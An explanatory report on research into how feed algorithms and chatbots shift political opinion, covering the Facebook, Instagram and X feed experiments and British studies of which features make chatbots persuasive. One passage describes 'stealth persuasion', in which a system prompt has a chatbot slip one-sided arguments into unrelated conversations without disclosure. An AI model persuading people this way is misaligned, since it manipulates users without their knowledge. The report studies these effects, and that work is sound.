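# Persuasion and cultural bias in language models and social media feeds, and their effects on public opinion

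## How feeds and chatbots reach people, and how effects on opinion are measured

People now get some of their political information from social media feeds and chatbots. A feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook or X shows to each user. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a program that writes answers to what a user types. A feed can influence opinion through which posts it shows and in what order, and a chatbot can do so through the content and wording of its answers. Political scientists and computer scientists run experiments to measure this influence, and they question chatbots systematically to find out whose values the answers resemble. The European Union, the United States and China have begun to regulate some aspects of feeds and chatbots.

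### Feed algorithms

A feed algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. The term in computer science and European law is "recommender system". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that these algorithms largely determine who sees a post.

The software usually begins by collecting candidate posts. The code that X published in January 2026 draws them from the accounts a user follows and also from the rest of the platform, where a machine-learning system looks for posts likely to interest that user, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The software then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or share it. It combines the estimates into a score, which in simplified form is

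score = a × P(like) + b × P(reply) + c × P(share) + …

where P stands for a probability and the company chooses the weights a, b and c. Posts with high scores go to the top. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, examined the code that Twitter, now X, had released that March, and found the same kind of engagement prediction that most large platforms use.

A feed can acquire a political tilt even though nothing in this formula refers to politics, because some political posts draw more replies and shares than others. If attacks on opponents provoke many replies, and the company gives replies a large weight, users will see more attacks. Researchers therefore often compare the algorithmic feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. On a platform like X, switching between the two feeds changes both the order of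 the posts and whether posts from unfollowed accounts appear.

### Language models, and where political content enters them

A large language model (a model, for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict text. Given some words, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot is a model that people talk to. Political content can enter its answers at four points.

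Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Claims and phrasings that occur often in that text become more likely in the model's output, even if no one at the company chose them. An organisation that publishes a great deal of text, or has others republish it, may therefore influence a model without any contact with its maker.

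*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes the next stage, post-training, as the fine-tuning AI firms use to shape the behaviour of a model they have already built. In a common form, people or other models compare several answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A company's decisions about contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a side on abortion, take effect at this stage.

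The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives a chatbot and that users normally do not see. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without training the model, and the new wording then applies to every conversation that uses it.

When a chatbot searches the web while answering, its software sends a query to a search engine and places passages from the results in the model's input. The answer then depends partly on which pages came back. Web search is the only one of the four points that users can often inspect for themselves, since many chatbots list their sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from the Oxford centre's yearly survey of news audiences, reports that 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Since 9% of respondents used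 chatbots for news, that is a little under half of those users.

Readers cannot tell from a slanted answer alone which of these points produced it. The same sentence could come from skewed training text or from a line someone added to the system prompt. The cause affects the remedy, because a company can delete a line from the prompt immediately, but changing what a model learned in pretraining is slow and expensive.

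### How many people get news this way

Social media has a far larger audience for news than chatbots. In August 2026, 59% of American adults said they get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on a survey of 5,166 people. Facebook leads, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, compared with 34% on YouTube, 23% on Instagram, 20% on TikTok and 10% on X. Age makes a large difference on some platforms. On TikTok, 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over.

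In the same survey, 15% of adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% said they do so rarely and 65% said never (Pew Research Center, *News Platform Fact Sheet*, 2026). When Pew asked which source people prefer for news, 19% named social media and 1% named chatbots. In October 2026, only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about that year's midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

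These figures probably understate how many people read what models write about public affairs. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. About four in ten use them to search for information, and some of these people will get answers about politics that they don't think of as news. Six in ten adults also said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. But the Reuters Institute notes that Google switches its summaries off for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories.

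In an international survey, the Reuters Institute found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The most common use is asking follow-up questions about the news, which 42% of these users do, while 33% ask a chatbot whether a source is reliable. Many of these users are therefore asking chatbots to help interpret stories they have already come across elsewhere.

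### Measuring a change of opinion

Comparing the opinions of chatbot users and non-users does not reliably show how chatbots influence opinion, because the two groups differ to begin with. In the Reuters Institute's data, 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day, and use is also higher at both political extremes. Any gap in opinion between users and non-users might have existed before the users started using chatbots.

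Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people either to a treatment, such as a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, or to a control group that receives nothing or something irrelevant. In a large sample, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party, interest in politics and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the treatment caused the difference.

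Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 adults for a study of a tax on sugary drinks. They assign 1,000 to a chatbot that argues for the tax and 1,000 to one that talks about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The average rating is 54 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group.

The shift is 4 points on the 100-point scale. Studies often call this a shift of 4 percentage points, which is ambiguous because the phrase can also mean a change in the share of people who would vote a certain way. If the researchers also ask how people would vote, and 48% of the treatment group and 45% of the control group would vote for the tax, then support has shifted by 3 percentage points. A shift in the average rating doesn't necessarily produce the same shift in votes, because many people can move from 20 to 30 on the scale without changing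 their vote.

To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out opinions are. If the SD of the ratings is 25, the effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 SD. The estimates are also uncertain because chance affects who lands in which group. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point shift runs from about 1.8 to 6.2, which excludes zero. The interval for the 3-point shift in votes runs from about −1.4 to 7.4, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

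Now suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 people in the treatment group ever opened the conversation. The 4-point difference between everyone assigned to one group and everyone assigned to the other is still called the intent-to-treat effect. Researchers include the 500 people who never opened the conversation because those who did may care more about a sugar tax, so leaving the others out would undo the random assignment. To estimate the effect on those who took part, researchers divide 4 points by 0.5, the share who took part, which gives 8 points. This instrumental-variable estimate is valid if being assigned to the conversation had no effect on those who skipped it.

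The setting of an experiment also affects its results. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, assign them to a message or a conversation and ask about their views. In a field experiment, they assign the treatment while people use a product in close to ordinary conditions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that survey experiments with chatbots measure the effect of a persuasive conversation given that it takes place. Such experiments could overstate the effect in ordinary use, where few users raise any given political topic. They could also understate it, because a participant talks once to an unfamiliar program, whereas an ordinary user may trust a familiar chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and could return to a subject for weeks.

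### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means being exposed to it and understanding it, and then has to accept it. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the product of the two:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

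If a tenth of the public receives an argument and a fifth of those people accept it, 2% of the public change their minds. An argument has little effect if hardly anyone hears it, however convincing it is, or if everyone who hears it rejects it.

Zaller argued that political awareness has opposite effects on whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also reject more of those that conflict with their existing leanings, because they are better at noticing the conflict. People who pay no attention would be easy to persuade, but they seldom hear the argument. For many messages, people with moderate awareness therefore change their opinions most.

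Survey experiments with chatbots largely ensure that people receive an argument, so they measure whether people accept it. Figures on chatbot use, such as Pew's, are only a loose guide to reception, because getting news from a chatbot is not the same as receiving an argument from it. If Zaller is right, the current audience for chatbot news also looks hard to persuade, because it consists disproportionately of people who are very interested in news and people with strong political views. But their trust in chatbots suggests the opposite. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get there, compared with 17% of non-users. Reception is easier to achieve through feeds, because people open them for many reasons and come across news incidentally.

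Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects persuasive chatbots to be limited in what they can do because getting people's attention is hard and changing an opinion they already hold is harder. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is much smaller than the tiny cost of generating the text would suggest.

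### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Research on election campaigns provides a baseline for judging the effects of newer media. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context…* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, showing 49 advertisements to about 34,000 people in all. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small for attack and promotional advertisements, in contested states and elsewhere, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

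*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, telephone calls, mail and advertising. Its best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day did have an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also persuaded people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance.

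Both works mainly concern candidates whose party voters already knew, and the 2016 nominees were very well known. A shift of several points on an obscure policy is therefore less remarkable than the same shift in a presidential race. A result measured minutes after a conversation is also more comparable to the results of the advertising experiments, which measured effects soon after exposure, than to a count of votes weeks later.

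### Reasons, deception and the opinion of a whole public

Simon reserves the word persuasion for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and uses manipulation for influence that bypasses this process by deceiving them. With chatbots, the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot offers accurate arguments for the sugar tax during a conversation about recipes, because a system prompt tells it to. The user can check each argument but does not know that someone has arranged for only one side to appear. A useful distinction is between overt persuasion, in which the chatbot openly argues a position, and stealth persuasion, in which it inserts arguments into ordinary use without disclosure. A measured shift of 4 points does not show which of these took place or whether the arguments were true, so researchers have to check the claims and the disclosure separately.

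A change in individuals' opinions is also different from a change in public opinion as a whole. If 15% of a country's adults had the sugar-tax conversation and each moved up by 8 points, the national average would rise by 1.2 points. It would rise by less if the effect faded, and perhaps not at all if another chatbot argued the opposite case to as many people, even though many individuals would have changed their minds. If several popular chatbots share a slant, the worry is that its effects would add up because there would be no equally large push in the other direction.

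Experiments on individuals can entirely miss effects that also reach the control group. When a feed rewards attacks on opponents, politicians and publishers may write more of them, and people in the control group will also read those attacks or hear about them from friends. Opinion then moves in both groups, but the experiment measures only the difference between them, which stays the same.

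## Experiments on the feed algorithms of Facebook, Instagram and X

Researchers can learn from published code which reactions a platform rewards, but they need experiments to find out whether the resulting feed changes anyone's opinions. Some researchers have switched users between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Others have left the platform's algorithm running and used a browser extension to move certain posts up or down. The switching experiments found no effect on political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. On X, they found an effect only when users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one.

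### From predicted reactions to an ordered feed

A post's score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, so a company can reorder a feed by changing only the weights. Suppose a user has three posts waiting: a friend's holiday photo, a news report on the city budget, and an attack on a politician the user dislikes. The probabilities and weights below are invented.

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 2 | Score with weights 1, 10, 2 | Score with weights 1, 1, 10 |
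|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Budget report | 8% | 1% | 6% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Attack | 5% | 8% | 3% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 1 for a reply and 2 for a share, the photo comes first and the attack last. The company can change this order without any change in the user or the posts. If it raises the weight for replies to 10, the attack's score becomes 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.91, and the attack moves to the top. If it raises the weight for shares instead, the budget report comes first.

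Companies can also give a reaction a negative weight. Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance that the user will click "not interested" on the attack, and a 0.5% chance for each of the other posts. In the version that favours replies, a weight of −20 for that click cuts the attack's score from 0.91 to 0.11. The photo falls only to 0.32 and the budget report to 0.20, so the attack drops back to last place.

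The weights that Twitter published in 2023 were more lopsided than these. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites figures showing that one reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author was worth 150. X published its current working weights on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a link to a post now counted 40 times as much as a like. Narayanan warned, however, that doubling a post's score could less than double its reach or more than double it, depending on the user and the post.

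Bekavac and Mayer also traced how the 2025 version of X's software built the algorithmic feed, which X calls "For You". The software gathered some 1,700 candidate posts, scored them, removed those that were too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixed the rest with advertisements. After predicting users' reactions, it adjusted some scores. With the default settings, a reply from an account the user did not follow kept about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) of its score. But the published code had zeros in place of all 30 engagement weights, because X kept the working values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore see which reactions the software predicted, but not which ones raised a post's score.

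### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a team of academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting American users a chronological feed and left others on the usual algorithm. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

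The researchers had hypothesised that a chronological feed would reduce polarization on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The chronological feed did not detectably change polarization or any other political attitude they measured. In two companion experiments, the project's researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds and showed other users fewer posts from like-minded sources. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that political attitudes did not notably change in any of the three experiments.

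Several things could explain the lack of an effect. Three months may be too short, or the changes in the feed may have offset each other, since users saw fewer insults but more untrustworthy content. Most users had also had the algorithmic feed for years, and the effect of taking it away from them could differ from the effect of introducing it to new users.

Meta's involvement raised a separate concern, because the company ran the algorithm that served as the control condition and changed it during the study. The academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds. It could not censor findings, according to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from UT Austin's Moody College of Communication.

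### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from untrustworthy news, when the study had partly tested the temporary version.

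Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a different dataset from Meta and estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. The two figures use different definitions of untrustworthy content, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop and had applied throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed without them would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The correction from 40.9% should be smaller than this, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day. But a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the measures' effect, which would make the correction larger.

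*Science* published the critique with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. Bagchi and colleagues noted that the original authors had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been open about them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal saw no need for a correction, and Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions.

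The critique most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. It affects the finding on attitudes less directly, because Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. Still, if Meta had reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed to unusually low levels for part of the study, the comparison could have missed some harm that the ordinary feed causes.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

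In 2023 X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed called "Following", so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited participants through the polling firm YouGov, all Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Their main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the surveys before and after this period.

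Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed where they were. Among those who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The table gives each group's results on three questions and on whether people followed any conservative account.

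| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
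| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into a single index, which moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Engagement with X rose by 0.14 SD.

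These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include people who did not stay on the assigned feed. About 85% of participants said they stayed on it always or most of the time. Among those whose browsers the researchers could check, 89% were on their assigned feed.

Neither experiment changed partisanship or affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Someone could decide that the investigations of Trump were illegitimate without changing party or disliking Democrats more. Party loyalties are also hard to shift in seven weeks, whereas many people had probably thought less about the investigations or Zelensky.

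The shifts are large compared with those in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, where the average advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. But participants on X saw seven weeks of posts rather than a single advertisement, and they were asked about current issues rather than how they would vote.

The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample is too small to establish this difference firmly, but the pattern fits Zaller's argument that people often reject messages that conflict with their leanings.

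Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The combined index moved by 0.017 SD, still in the conservative direction, and the reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside that range. This experiment had three times as many participants as the one that switched the algorithm on, so a small sample can't explain the difference.

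### Newly followed accounts and the lasting effect

To see what the algorithm had changed, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra pay to install a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, algorithmic and chronological. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then classified more than 268,000 posts from each type of feed by political leaning and type of account. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

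Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Adjusted for differences between users, the increase was 2.9 percentage points, or about 20%. Liberal posts increased by only 1 point. They were still more common, at about a third of both feeds, perhaps partly because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

There was a larger change in who wrote the posts. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share from conservative activists rose by 2.8 percentage points and the share from liberal activists by 3.1, but conservatives started from a lower base, so their relative gain was larger.

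Participants who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists than the comparison group did, by 0.18 SD, but did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. Those who switched it off did not change whom they followed. This may explain the asymmetry, because people who follow an activist they found through the algorithmic feed keep seeing that activist's posts even in a chronological feed.

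Gauthier and colleagues tested this by looking at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people assigned to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment, so the change in whom people followed did affect what they would see with the algorithm off.

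The evidence that following these accounts changed people's opinions is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow activists. In the group that switched the algorithm on, the share of people following a conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share with a negative or neutral view of Zelensky rose by about twice as much. Direct exposure to posts in the feed probably explains part of the change in opinion. The experiment is also hard to treat as a first encounter with the algorithm, because the algorithmic feed was the default and many people on the chronological feed had presumably used it before. Switching it on still affected them, possibly because the algorithm or the posts on X had changed since then.

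If the explanation is right, the Facebook and Instagram result looks less reassuring, because Guess and colleagues only removed the algorithm, and users would have kept the accounts they had found through it. For the same reason, users would gain less from switching to the feed without profiling that European law requires the largest platforms to offer.

### Objections to the X result

People who used the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it over the default. They were slightly older than people on the default feed, more often white, and more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%), and they used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the two groups on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting cannot adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might influence both the choice of feed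 and the reaction to it. The effect of switching the algorithm on therefore applies most directly to the quarter of active users who had opted out of it, and may be larger or smaller for other users.

The individual results are also not very precise. The p-values are 0.023 for policy priorities, 0.022 for the Trump investigations and 0.009 for Zelensky. A p-value of 0.02 means that, if the feed had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in about 2 experiments out of 100. Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will show such a difference by chance. A simple correction for testing three outcomes would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the Zelensky p-value would fall below it. The combined index is stronger evidence because it tests all the questions at once and has a p-value of 0.004. The range of plausible effects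 is still wide, from a third of the reported size to nearly twice it.

About a fifth of the participants dropped out between the surveys. Dropout rates were almost identical in the two assigned feeds, but people who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). That could create a false effect if, for example, liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed left the study. The researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left, a method known as Lee bounds, and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

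The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued that the algorithm promotes whatever is highly engaging, which happened to be more conservative in this setting, and that the same kind of ranking could favour other politics elsewhere (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Huszár and colleagues had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-leaning content before Elon Musk bought the company. The 2023 experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

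X has since replaced much of the software. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid "Blue" subscription by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. If subscribers in 2023 leaned right, the multipliers could have produced some of the conservative tilt without any political rule. By 2025 X had removed the multipliers or left them in code that no longer ran, though the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input. The 2025 code also had a label for each post's political inclination. They found that no part of the published ranking code used this label, but the system could record how many left- and right-leaning posts it had shown to each user.

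In January 2026 Musk said that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November, Social Media Today reported. X now says that a model built on Grok, the company's language model, ranks posts by predicting engagement, and that the predictions are still combined using weights. In October 2026 Musk said X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of viewing time from Twitter's formula, because people pause over trashy posts that they would never share. The 2023 experiment is still good evidence that a feed algorithm can move opinions, but because the algorithm has changed since then, it is weak evidence about the size or direction of X's influence today.

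### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching the whole algorithm changes many things at once, including the number of news reports, jokes and attacks a user sees. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues isolated one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed on X, sent the posts to a server and displayed them in a new order, which delayed the first load by about three seconds.

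On the server, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased treatment of political facts. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before any intervention.

The study took place in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. It lasted ten days, three with normal use and seven with altered feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the treatment group's own political side, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with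 an unaltered feed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments support each other because their effects are similar in size and opposite in direction. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

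The researchers equate the size of each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. They did not measure how long the shifts lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. The effects on emotion appear to have been brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, but the difference was no longer significant in the final survey.

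This result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that turning on X's algorithm had no detectable overall effect on polarization, because the two studies changed and measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all strongly hostile posts from some feeds, whereas switching between X's two feeds changes several things at once, including a large change in the amount of entertainment. Piccardi and colleagues also measured only warmth towards the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization with partisanship in one measure.

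### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month experiment around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms, three of which came from a competition among researchers. The first algorithm promoted posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. The third showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, the fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources.

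On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, as people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. All five estimated effects were reductions, but only two were statistically significant on their own: promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage (0.042 SD) and adding news (0.044 SD). The researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy across party lines or support for partisan violence.

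Even the largest of these effects is small. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which one-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as a single message or exercise, had an average effect of 5.4 degrees. They argue that a small change in ranking may still be worth more, because a platform can apply it to every user indefinitely. The length of the trial supports their argument, since earlier experience in the industry suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. The survey evidence is weaker because only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

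Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A less polarizing feed would not necessarily greatly reduce the time users spend on a platform.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform would achieve a larger reduction than they did. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly use social media on phones. Politicians and journalists also had no reason to change what they wrote for a few thousand participants, but they might if a platform stopped rewarding outrage for all its users.

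## The British experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can write an argument for one user and answer that user's objections, which a feed algorithm can't do. The largest experiments on such conversations were run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, together with colleagues at Oxford and other universities. A conversation of about ten minutes moved participants' agreement with a policy by an average of roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, but most of that shift disappeared within months. Chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive.

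### How the levers study worked

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested 19 models on British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 positions covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, and were balanced between left-wing and right-wing views. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

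Reports of the study give two different sample sizes. The University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000 participants. That figure is the sum for the three experiments (29,560 + 27,605 + 19,812 = 76,977), so it counts people again if they took part in more than one. There were 42,357 different people, judging by their Prolific accounts. They had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, in which the chatbots made 466,769 fact-checkable claims.

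Across all the versions the researchers tested, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. The advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved candidate ratings by only about 1 point when converted to the same scale. But many of the 707 positions concerned policies that participants had probably thought little about.

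### The effect of each lever

The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to its effect. The baseline is the effect without the change.

| Change | Baseline (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 10.6 | 1.6 |
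| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The written message was a 200-word argument by the same model. With both models, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message. Part of this advantage may arise because people read much more text in a nine-minute conversation than in the message.

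Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation, the researchers' measure of size, added about 1.6 points, so a model with a hundred times the computation of the best models of early 2025 would gain only about 3.2 points. This trend was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models, probably because each company does its own post-training. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was the same size. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

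Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model examples of good answers and adjust it until it tends to write similar ones. They used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment as examples, but the models trained on them were not significantly more persuasive.

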